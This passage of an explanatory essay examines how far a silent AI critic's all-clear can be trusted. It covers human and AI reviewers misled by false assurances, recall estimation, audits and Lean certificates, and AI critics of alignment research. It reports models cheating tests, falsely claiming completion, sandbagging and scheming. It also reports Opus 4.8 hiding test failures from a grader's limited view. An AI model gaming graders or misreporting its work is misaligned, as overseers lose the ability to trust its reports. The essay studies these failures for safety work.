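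The groups that saw a message on every image missed more cancers, and the gap in miss rate between flagged and unflagged cancers was larger for them. They raised about as many false alarms as the others. The group that saw either "Cancer Present" or no message missed the fewest cancers. A group that saw "Cancer Likely" or no message missed more, and it missed a larger share of flagged cancers than of unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar couldn't explain.

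None of these three studies included people who worked without software. A higher miss rate for unmarked cancers than for marked ones doesn't prove that people relaxed, because a correct mark makes a cancer easier to find. But Kunar and Watson cite earlier laboratory studies in which people missed more cancers when the software failed than when they had no software.

### AI reviewers accept assurances too

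The reviewer may itself be an AI, and Liu and Gao tested whether AI reviewers make similar mistakes. They used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each containing a function with a known vulnerability and its repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors judged whether functions were vulnerable in a total of 16,572 audits.

In most audits, the model also received notes from an analysis program Liu and Gao had built. The notes listed risky operations in the function, the safety checks that protected them, and any missing protection. Liu and Gao then falsified some of the notes. For one vulnerable function, for example, the notes included a false assurance that line 12 checks that a number isn't negative, when line 12 only returns −1. For the repaired functions, the falsified notes included a false alarm that an existing check was missing or didn't work.

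Each false note was compared with a true note about the same operation in the same function, so the code, task and subject were identical and only the note's truth differed. The table shows the results for five of the configurations.

| Model | Change in vulnerabilities detected with false assurances, percentage points | Answers that disputed a false assurance, % | Answers that disputed a false alarm, % |
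|---|---|---|---|
| kimi-k3 | −19 | 24 | 61 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | −14 (not significant) | 7 | 26 |
| deepseek-chat | −11 | 28 | 80 |
| qwen-plus | −1 (not significant) | 45 | 36 |
| deepseek-flash | +4 (not significant) | 14 | 49 |

False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. They helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions when given false alarms and 67% when given true notes. After a false alarm, the model typically looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. When a note offered an assurance instead, the model more often repeated it as fact and moved on.

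Accuracy can hide this tendency. A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable will catch most vulnerabilities whatever the notes say. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moves verdicts toward its own claim:

$$A = \big[P(\text{safe} \mid \text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{true notes})\big] - \big[P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{true notes})\big].$$

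The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers repaired ones. If a model follows both kinds of false note equally, $A$ is zero.

They devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they wrote down their prediction and analysis before testing it on seven new models, though nobody outside the team recorded the date of the prediction. On average, false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 11 points, while false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 6. The mean of $A$ was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and it was positive for six of the seven models.

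Some of the 11-point drop may come from losing a correct warning rather than from the false assurance itself. The true note about a vulnerable function included a warning that a check was missing, and the false assurance replaced it. When Liu and Gao deleted the assurances from the altered notes, deepseek-chat detected no more vulnerabilities than it had with them in place.

Deepseek-chat could usually recognize a false assurance when asked. In a separate call that only compared each note with the code, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, but only 2% of the true assurances. It also rejected 45% of the correct warnings, so a team that used this model to check a critic's flags could discard many real ones.

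Instructions within the audit didn't reliably help. Telling deepseek-chat to quote the code before relying on a note produced a gain that could have been due to chance. Presenting each assurance as a claim to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% in the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% in a new set, which wasn't statistically significant. Liu and Gao had chosen this wording because it did best of four on the first set, so the first result probably overstated its effect.

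They had more success when they checked the notes in a separate call and gave the auditing model a list of the claims that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% ($p = 0.002$), with no loss when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the rise from 78% to 84% wasn't significant ($p = 0.13$), so the evidence is clear for only one of the two models. In development tests, deleting the refuted claims helped about half as much as showing them. This makes sense, because a refuted assurance that a check exists warns the auditing model that the check is missing.

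The functions were short, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. The effect also varied between samples. False assurances didn't mislead qwen-plus in the first set, but they lowered its detection by 11 points in the last one.

### What a team can do

Patterson and Kunar's results favor hiding all-clears from human reviewers. But a reviewer who sees no flags and knows the critic has run can still guess that it found nothing. A stricter arrangement, which none of these studies tested, would keep the critic's output from the reviewer entirely and have someone else test the flags.

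Little is lost by hiding an untrusted critic's "no flaws found" from reviewers, because it contains no information about particular checks in the code. Liu and Gao's results for AI reviewers seem to conflict with this, since deleting assurances didn't help when they were false and lowered deepseek-chat's detection by 10 points when they were true. But those assurances described particular checks in the code, and they were correct unless the researchers had altered them. If a critic makes a specific claim, such as that line 12 checks the index, a team can have the claim checked separately instead of deleting it.

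The case for having reviewers judge the work first is weaker than the drop from 29% to 21% suggests, because the drop came from misplaced marks. In Liu and Gao's development tests, judging first did little against false assurances either. People may also search less carefully from the start if they know help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image when they expected to see the software's marks afterwards. Kunar thinks her own results are evidence against this worry, but she compared two ways of showing the marks and had no group without marks.

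When reviewers judge first, the team has a record of what they found without the critic. If reviewers begin to miss more of the flaws that the critic later flags and the checker confirms, they may be relaxing.

None of these experiments directly tested a fixed review budget, meaning the same number of reviewers and hours whatever the critic reports. A fixed budget would keep reviewers and their hours from being cut, but it can't make reviewers use the time well. In one of Kunar and Watson's experiments, participants had ten seconds for each image but answered in less than two on average.

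Reviewers should also not treat the critic's flags as a checklist. In a pilot study, Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat audit 30 pairs of functions, and it judged both versions correctly for 10 pairs. When they presented the analysis program's notes as a checklist, the number fell to five or six, because the model called more functions safe after working through the list.

A critic could make reviewers less alert even if they never see its output, because it makes flaws rarer in the work they review. Kunar describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Suppose the journal receives 1,000 proofs, 100 of them flawed, and upheld flags remove 60 of those before the referees begin. About 4% of the proofs the referees read are then flawed,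 instead of 10%. Reading a proof differs from scanning an image, but referees who rarely find an error may well stop expecting one.

The journal could avoid this by sending the referees every proof, including those with an upheld flag, without telling them which ones were flagged, but they would then spend time on proofs the journal is going to return anyway. Occasionally including a proof with a planted flaw would take less of their time and test whether they are still alert. Kunar reports that when Evans and colleagues slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into a clinic's normal workload, trained readers missed the cancer 30% of the time.

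## Can a critic's silence ever count as evidence?

A journal can use planted flaws to test the critic as well as the referees. If the critic reports nearly all of them, it seems wasteful to ignore its silence about other proofs. The one-way gate doesn't depend on the critic's recall, so it can ignore that silence. Giving silence any weight requires an estimate of how often the critic misses flaws, and every way of getting that estimate adds an assumption.

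### Planted flaws

If the journal plants a flaw in each of 100 sound proofs and the critic finds them all, the journal can be 95% confident that the critic's recall on such flaws is at least 97%. That is too low for the olympiad example, where silence lowered the chance of an error from 47% to 1% only if recall was about 98.8%. To establish that recall with the same confidence, the journal would need the critic to find about 250 planted flaws without missing one (arithmetic).

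The result carries over to real work only if real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, nearly every system found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. The strongest systems still found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed most of the blatant ones. A tester can therefore raise or lower a critic's measured recall by choosing which errors to plant.

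Planted flaws can also leave traces in the text. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), an AI inserted contradictions into research papers, and people reviewed 50 of these contradictions. They judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighboring sentences, though only 8% seemed obviously AI-written. Every review system in the study did worse on real mistakes than on the inserted contradictions.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) planted wrong figures in short briefs about three companies' finances. An AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors in which the wrong figure was copied from another company in the same brief, and so appeared twice, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. *RTLReviewBench* reports that artificial bugs in hardware designs had concealed how many bugs AI reviewers miss, and recommends testing with real defects where possible. Real defects have a drawback too, since a well-known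 error may be described in the model's training data.

With an untrusted critic, the journal also has to assume that the critic can't distinguish planted flaws from natural ones. Otherwise the critic could report every planted flaw and stay silent about others. The journal could test this assumption by mixing the two kinds and asking the critic which flaws are planted. If the critic can identify them, the recall figure is unreliable. If it appears unable to, that is weaker evidence, because a strategic critic would hide that ability.

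### Estimating what two critics missed

Comparing two critics' reports makes it possible to estimate the number of unseen flaws without planting any. Suppose critic A reports 20 flaws in a long proof, critic B reports 15, 10 are on both lists, and the checker has upheld them all. B found half of A's flaws. If B also found half of all the flaws in the proof, the proof has 30. The critics have found 25 different flaws between them, so about 5 remain unseen.

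This method is called *capture-recapture*, because biologists use it to estimate animal populations from repeated catches. In symbols,

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{n_{AB}} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30,$$

where $n_{AB}$ is the number of flaws on both lists. According to *Context Engineering* (2026), Eick and colleagues applied the formula to software inspections. The data are easy to collect. As *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes, the method needs only the number of defects that each inspector alone found and the number that both found, here 10, 5 and 10. With counts this small, the estimate could easily be off by three or four flaws through chance alone.

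The bigger problem is the assumption that B is as likely to find a flaw A missed as one A found. Suppose the proof has 60 flaws, and 30 of them are omissions that neither critic can detect. The two lists are the same as before, so the estimate is still 30 flaws with 5 unseen, although 35 are unseen.

A milder difference between flaws also distorts the estimate. Suppose 20 of the 60 flaws are easy, and each critic finds 90% of those, while the other 40 are hard, and each critic finds 10% of those. Each critic finds 22 flaws on average, and about 16.6 are on both lists. The estimate comes to about 29. Since the critics have found about 27 between them, it suggests that 2 remain, when in fact 33 do. The critics worked separately and neither was hiding anything. In general,

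$$\frac{\hat{N}}{N} \approx \frac{\Pr(B \text{ finds a flaw})}{\Pr(B \text{ finds a flaw} \mid A \text{ found it})},$$

so the estimate is too low whenever the critics tend to find the same flaws. If they specialize instead, one in algebra and the other in citations, it is too high.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Because the total is known, the results allow a rough check of capture-recapture, which estimates the total number of errors from the overlap between two reviews. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by another company's model together found 85 of the errors (56.7%). Across all the reviews, 41.2% of the errors found by either model were found by both. If a single pair of reviews overlaps to the same degree, capture-recapture would estimate at most 103 errors in total (our calculation). A team using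 that estimate would conclude that at most 18 errors were left to find, when there were 65.

A second model still helped in Song's experiment, since two reviews by the original model found only 42.7% of the errors. But the mixed pair didn't significantly outperform two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song, the preprint's only author, could not verify some of the original model's review records.

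### How often do models make the same mistakes?

The best recent evidence on shared errors comes from AI judges rather than critics looking for flaws. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

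The average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges. For $n$ judges with an average correlation of $\rho$, the number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

so these three judges are worth about 1.4. A panel of ten, made by prompting five much weaker models in two ways each, had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5.

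If two critics each miss 8% of flaws and their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.6% of flaws. If their misses coincide 7.7 times as often, both will miss about 5%, and the second critic's silence adds little evidence beyond the first's.

Using a second critic from another company may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as leading models from the same company. A leading model and a weak one shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07, but weak models also make more mistakes. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a panel of eleven strong and weak models.

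*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in fact-checking. A Qwen model and a Gemma model, built by different companies, both misjudged 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. But some shared errors may be due only to mistaken or disputed answer keys. The data in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* can't distinguish that cause from similar training or unstated conventions.

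*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) points the other way. It tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 could tell if an AI agent's work met a list of requirements. On average, the models' errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The overlap on coding tasks was low partly because GPT-5.4 was too strict while the other two were too lenient. A strict judge rejects work that meets a requirement and a lenient one accepts work that doesn't, so those errors can't overlap. How much the models' silence counts as evidence depends on how often they overlook the same failure, which an overlap figure for all kinds of error can understate.

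### Three hundred clean audits

A team can audit the critic's all-clears directly instead of estimating its recall. People thoroughly examine a random sample of the programs the critic has cleared and count how many have a flaw.

If 1% of the cleared programs are flawed, the chance that $k$ audits all come out clean is $0.99^k$, which falls below 5% at $k = 299$. After 299 clean audits, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the cleared programs are flawed. To show that the error rate is at most $q$, the number of clean audits must be

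$$k \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}.$$

Lijo uses this rule to decide when people can stop checking an AI's drafts. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 financial briefs without an error, which puts its error rate below 2.1%. Lijo calls the count of 140 generous because the briefs drew on only 20 sets of company filings. If briefs based on the same filings tend to be right or wrong together, the 140 audits could provide as little evidence as 20 independent ones, and the limit would rise to about 14% (our calculation).

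Auditors also miss flaws. If they find the flaw in only 60% of flawed programs, 299 clean audits limit the error rate to about 1.7%, not 1%. A team that wants to allow for one flaw among the audits needs about 470 of them to support the 1% limit. Thoroughly auditing 300 fifty-page proofs could easily take more work than the critic would save, so the method is better suited to short, numerous items.

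The rule assumes that later work resembles the audited work, so Lijo limits it to audits "on this kind of task". The assumption fails if the author or the critic behaves differently when more is at stake. Suppose a company has 10,000 programs, and ten of them handle payments. The author puts a backdoor in only those ten, and the critic clears them all. A random sample of 300 programs would miss all ten about 74% of the time. The company would then correctly conclude that at most 1% of its programs are flawed, even though every payment program contains a backdoor.

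Choosing the sample after the critic has finished prevents it from being careful only on work it knows people will audit, but here the sample would still usually miss the ten programs. The company could audit payment programs as a separate group, but with so few, it would have to audit them all, and the critic's all-clear would save no work.

A reviewer's behavior can also change without bad faith. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review briefs containing nine figures and let it look up the source of each one. Under the instructions, a lookup counted as 3 minutes of work and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error. The true rate was 30%. When the reviewer was told this, no wrong figure got through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 9 of the 40 briefs went out with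 a wrong figure.

We could have learned nothing about the second condition from clean audits in the first, however many there were. Describing a missed error as less harmful should have a similar effect, although Lijo didn't test this. The study covers only one reviewer model, but it suggests a way to make silence more informative. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. Its mistakes came from not looking, so a record of its lookups would have shown which all-clears it gave without checking.

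### Questioning an AI until it has passed enough checks

Zhang and colleagues give a rule for accepting a claim without relying on the AI's past record. A person questions the AI about one fixed claim and checks its answers. For each check, the person needs an upper limit $\bar{q}$ on the chance that a false claim would pass, and keeps a running score:

1. The score starts at 1.
2. After a passed check, the person multiplies the score by $1/\bar{q}$.
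3. After a failed check, the person rejects the claim.
4. When the score reaches $1/\delta$, the person accepts the claim. Here $\delta$ is the largest acceptable chance of accepting a false one.

If the person runs out of time before reaching the threshold, the claim is rejected by default.

Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time and $\delta$ is 1%. Each pass doubles the score, and the threshold is 100. Six passes bring the score to 64 and seven to 128, so the person accepts after seven. The probability that a false claim passes all seven checks is at most 1/128, or about 0.8%.

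The guarantee holds even if the AI adapts its answers and the person chooses each question based on the last answer. For a false claim, the score doubles at most half the time and otherwise drops to zero, so it never rises on average. Because it also starts at 1 and never goes below zero, it has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100.

People make mistakes when they check, and the rule allows for this. If a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most $q$, and the person performs it correctly with probability at least $c$, then

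$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1-q).$$

With $q = 1/2$ and $c = 99\%$, seven passes are still enough, and a true claim has at least a 93% chance of surviving them if the AI answers every question adequately. With $c = 90\%$, the person needs eight passes, and that minimum chance falls to 43% (arithmetic). The rule protects against false claims, but it also rejects some true ones.

The added assumption is the limit $q$, which has to hold for every strategy the AI might use. Freivalds' test of a matrix product has a proven limit of one half. An average from past reviews can't replace such a limit. A critic with 50% recall may miss the same flaw every time, so seven reviews of a proof that flag nothing don't necessarily lower the chance of a flaw as much as seven passed Freivalds tests would. Even checks with a proven limit can be too weak to be practical. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an organizer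 who picks one of a schedule's 100 requirements at random each time, and checks it correctly 90% of the time, would need more than 300 passes, even with $\delta$ at 5%.

An earlier experiment shows what can happen without a proven limit. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model, the prover, defend an answer with a few specific claims. A second model, the verifier, acted as the critic. It could accept the answer (an all-clear), reject it or challenge the weakest claim. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many subjects. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' later breakdown and counts only answers that the verifier accepted and the prover never changed.

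| Questions | Prover and verifier | Right answers accepted, % | Wrong answers accepted, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 54.2 | 4.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 66.9 | 14.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5 | 36.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 32.1 |

On GPQA Diamond, acceptance was good evidence that an answer was right. On the harder test, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. The answers it accepted were right 15.2% of the time, about seven percentage points less often than the rest. The later paper's confidence interval for this difference just includes zero, so the result doesn't establish that Haiku's acceptance was evidence against an answer, but it clearly wasn't useful evidence that an answer was right. Sedoc and colleagues suggest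 that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate.

The stronger pair did better on the same questions, but 41% of the answers it accepted were still wrong. Sedoc and colleagues say this kind of breakdown can be detected without knowing the right answers. But comparing accepted answers with the others requires a set of questions with known answers, so someone with a new question can't tell from the verifier's acceptance whether the question is too hard for it to judge reliably.

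These provers were giving their honest best answers. Zhang and colleagues later told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each GPQA Diamond question, and Haiku accepted 6.1% of those answers. Haiku accepted 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defense, but the difference could be due to chance. Testing two kinds of deception can't establish a limit on how often other kinds would succeed.

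### A proof instead of an all-clear

A *certificate* is evidence of correctness that a trusted checker can test, so there is no need to give the critic's silence any weight. Some of the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 include one, a proof written in Lean. If Lean's checking program accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether the model that wrote it was honest or whether any critic looked at it.

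People still have to trust the checking program and the proof's starting assumptions. Lean can list those assumptions, so a reader can see whether the author has slipped in an unproved one. Lean also rejects any step that doesn't follow, so it can catch a sign error that might survive many readings of a written argument.

Lean can't check whether the formal theorem says what its author meant. Zhang and colleagues note that their own guarantees likewise cover only the claim as formalized. For example, the lemma that $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every whole number $n$ is false at $n = 40$, so Lean would never accept a proof of it. But a formal version restricted to $n$ below 40 is true and easy to prove. A manuscript could state the general lemma in English, attach a valid proof of the restricted one, and rely on the general one later in a part that nobody has formalized.

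Other mismatches are harder to spot. A theorem about every even prime greater than 2 is true whatever it claims, because no such numbers exist. A long list of conditions can also rule out every case, but less obviously. A formula copied from a textbook can mean something different in Lean because of how Lean defines its operations. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, since that number system has no negatives.

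Someone who understands the subject has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, since a theorem may take only a few lines to state even if its proof runs to many thousands. But the reader also has to check the definitions the statement uses, which can be long. An untrusted critic can help by looking for a case where the two versions differ, such as $n = 40$ here, which the reader can verify in a minute. If the critic finds no such case, the reader has another all-clear and still needs to read the statement.

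## Could untrusted critics check alignment research and safety assessments?

Nobody knows how to write "this AI model is safe to release" as a theorem that Lean could certify. People deciding whether to release a model rely on experiments, arguments and judgment, and AI may soon supply much of all three. Developers plan to have AI systems do a large part of the research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A second AI could criticize that research.

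Paul Christiano, who proposed the debate method with Irving and Amodei, wrote in 2022 that AI help in noticing subtle problems with AI behavior was a critical step in the most realistic plans for aligning powerful systems. He thought Saunders and colleagues' study of critiques was probably the best published example of such help, though not yet a convincing demonstration. Critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries, but Christiano pointed out that when the researchers tested whether critiques also made people's overall ratings faster and more accurate, the effect was too small to give a clear result.

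### Experiments, proofs and arguments

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The last column of this table adds what a critic could offer as a witness.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment | Possible witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A clear numerical measure | Reducing how often a model cheats on tests | A case where the number improves but the behavior doesn't |
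| Normal science | Experiments, data and mathematics | Showing that training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere | A failed replication or a wrong calculation |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Judging a safety plan that nobody can test yet | Sometimes a counterexample, often only a counterargument |

Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of evaluating the first two kinds and a weaker record with the third, where experts can disagree for decades. He therefore expects developers to automate experimental alignment research first. AI researchers could then run large numbers of experiments on ways to evaluate the conceptual work, such as debate or splitting a hard judgment into easier ones. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce recent string theory results with help from an AI that has never seen those results.

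Carlsmith doesn't assume that such methods will go far enough. He doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new string theory, even with AI systems debating it for them.

How much checking a piece of work needs also depends on who produced it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a manager's review can catch an employee's accidental bugs but not bugs the employee has hidden. The review may still be adequate if the manager has good evidence that the employee isn't hiding any. A team can act on a critic's upheld flags without this kind of evidence about the critic, but it needs such evidence about the author before relying on the research.

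An author with its own aims could also withhold good research, which Carlsmith calls "sandbagging". A critic can find errors in the papers it receives, but it has no error to point to when a paper is simply much worse than the author could have written.

### Ten sound papers and a wrong conclusion

Carlsmith notes that a case for a model's safety is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine varied experiments into one estimate of the risk. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Irving and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), argues that this step could fail badly.

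They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people study the next. The result is an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of

$$\Pr(\text{the next model is not scheming} \mid \text{evidence}),$$

where a scheming model is one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the next model, which then helps to assess its own successor. The argument grants that the first AI isn't scheming. Even so, the assessment could be confidently wrong.

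One reason is that nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe and wait to see what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the powerful model, and people may consistently err in one direction.

The other reason is that the pieces of evidence may share a weakness. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and ten papers each report a test that it passed. A model that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100.

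Now suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of why AI models behave as they do. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case every model passes every test. The chance that this model is scheming is then

$$\frac{0.2\,(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10})}{0.8 + 0.2\,(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10})} \approx 0.025,$$

or about 1 in 41 (our calculation). That is a hundred times the first figure, and a thousand more papers of the same kind would barely lower it.

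Each paper may report its own test correctly, so a critic that reviews them one at a time could find nothing wrong. A critic that looks for assumptions the papers share might describe how to train a small model that schemes and still passes all ten tests. Researchers could then train that model and run the tests. If the critic is right, this one model undermines all ten papers. But some assumptions may fail only in models more capable than any that researchers can safely study, and then nobody can produce a counterexample in time.

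*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot than errors in human research. Training an AI to win human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and they can produce more papers than people have time to read carefully. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under study that it is being tested. An AI critic could usefully flag the file name because a person can confirm the problem at a glance.

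Current models already misreport their work under pressure. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. The four researchers say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but expect catching them to become harder as the tasks get harder to verify.

Most sciences recover from mistakes like these. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. But if a safety assessment wrongly clears a dangerous AI, people could discover the mistake through the very catastrophe that the assessment was supposed to rule out.

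### A decision to deploy is an all-clear

A developer that releases a model relies on the claim that the model won't cause a catastrophe in any of the situations it will meet. This has the same form as the claim that all 400 steps of a proof hold. A critic can provide a reason against release, such as a reproducible case in which the model sabotages a safety test. If the critic provides none, the developer still needs a reason to release the model.

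The journal could fall back on its two referees, but the normal review of a safety assessment consists largely of the judgments that people may be getting wrong. If reviewers miss 90% of seriously flawed assessments and a critic catches 30% of those they miss, 63% of the seriously flawed assessments still get through. The critic has helped, but the developer would be unwise to rely on an assessment because it passed both checks.

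For some models, the developer may be able to argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This argument depends less on the model's motives, but it gets harder to make as models improve.

Every model has flaws, so not every upheld flag can block a release. People also have to decide which flaws are serious enough to do so. The developer will then fix those and ask the critic to look again. If the developer repeats this until the critic reports nothing more, it is relying on the critic's all-clear to approve the release, and the remaining flaws are the ones the critic can't find or won't mention.

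Some fixes make this worse. In a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which Carlsmith cites, training a model against bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its cheating without removing it. One precaution is to keep the tests used for assessment separate from training. In the *system card* (a published report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic says it did this.

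The same document describes an AI author defeating an AI critic. A grading model looked at the last 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's work record and told Opus 4.8 to continue if it saw evidence of failing tests. Opus 4.8 read the grader's script and decided the grader was wrong to reject its solution. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and set out to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. Anthropic says attempts to bypass graders were very rare, but the case shows why a critic's failure to report flaws is weak evidence that the work is sound when the author controls what the critic sees.

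### Can an AI earn the right to approve?

Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, answers an earlier version of the worry that people who can't evaluate alignment research will train AI to repeat their own mistakes persuasively. He proposes that developers grade an AI on how it investigates a question, such as whether it responds sensibly to evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. He suggests using questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policy affects university enrollment.

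Developers would then test whether the skill carries over to harder work. They could withhold everything published after 2020 from an AI's training and see whether it rediscovers the main results from that period. If it does well, they could have a panel of such AIs research and debate whether to deploy a model, and defer to the panel's answer.

That panel would be a certifier. Clymer argues that developers could trust it because it would have passed tests that don't depend on its own claims, and because its conclusions need only be better than the ones people would reach without it. He accepts that the plan fails if the AIs are already seriously misaligned, so other research has to rule that out first. Until then, a developer could still run the panel and use only its objections.

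In the discussion below the post, one reader objects that the real danger is subtly bad work that is hard to distinguish from good work. Clymer replies that AIs trained to look for subtle errors will find them, insofar as people can identify such errors during training. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* denies that people can reliably identify such errors in the judgments that matter most.

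Another reader distinguishes using AI to speed up research from deferring to it. This reader estimates that AIs that can finish week-long programming tasks but have few interesting ideas might speed up safety work five to ten times. Developers could use them this way without letting them approve anything. A third reader doubts the estimate because people would still need time to understand the experiments and correct the AI's mistakes.

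In Carlsmith's version of gradual delegation, researchers train an AI on easy problems, test it on harder ones they can still evaluate, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems they can't evaluate. He warns that a scheming AI could behave well at every step people can check.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* proposes similar experiments, including tasks that an expert can judge and a novice can't. The disagreement is about how much success would prove. A good record is strong evidence if the last step, from work people can check to work they can't, resembles the earlier steps. The four researchers argue that without a much better understanding of how AI systems generalize, nobody can tell whether it does.

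### Planting faults in safety research

Before relying on reviewers to catch errors in safety research, a developer would want to know how many they miss. Tests of this seem to be rare, although several people have proposed them:

- *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests having one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team looks for them with AI help.
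- Carlsmith suggests putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, finding people who can't see them, and measuring whether AI help changes that.
- *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post, describes a plan to give safety researchers faulty AI work without warning them. Researchers who missed simple flaws would probably miss complicated ones too.

The blogger now thinks the last plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, and names a study by Marks and colleagues as the closest anyone has come to trying it. In that study, several teams investigated a model that the researchers had tampered with. The fault was in the model, so the study didn't test whether people notice a fault in a report about a model.

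Results from ordinary research give some reason for concern. The AAAI-26 reviewing system was much worse at detecting that a paper misrepresented its significance than at finding technical errors, and drawing too strong a conclusion from a safety test is more like misrepresenting significance than making a technical error.

An AI critic might also recognize that it is in an experiment, which would make the result unreliable. When the AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.8 to tell real deployment data from synthetic copies of the same tasks, it was right 79% of the time.

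### When a model reviewed its maker's safety report

Anthropic gave a near-final draft of the alignment section of the Opus 4.8 system card to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Mythos Preview could read many of the company's internal discussions, including most of those about the assessment. Anthropic asked it to look for misrepresentations and missing concerns and to write a short opinion, which the company published.

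Mythos Preview raised three points. The right-hand column adds how a person could check each one.

| Flag | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The draft concludes that Opus 4.8's guessing about how graders would score it did not affect its outward behavior, but no evaluation specifically tests for gaming of the training process | Look for such an evaluation |
| Two sections discuss the model stopping work early and presenting this as a matter of principle, but the draft doesn't clearly connect them | Compare the sections |
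| A claim about transcripts from late in training may not rest on a check of the released version | Find out which version the researchers checked |

These flags are useful. The first is that one of the report's reassuring conclusions lacks a supporting measurement, which people can check without trusting Mythos Preview. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of this behavior. The card's list of key findings still says that the trend "did not translate to more unwanted outward behavior", without mentioning the missing measurement.

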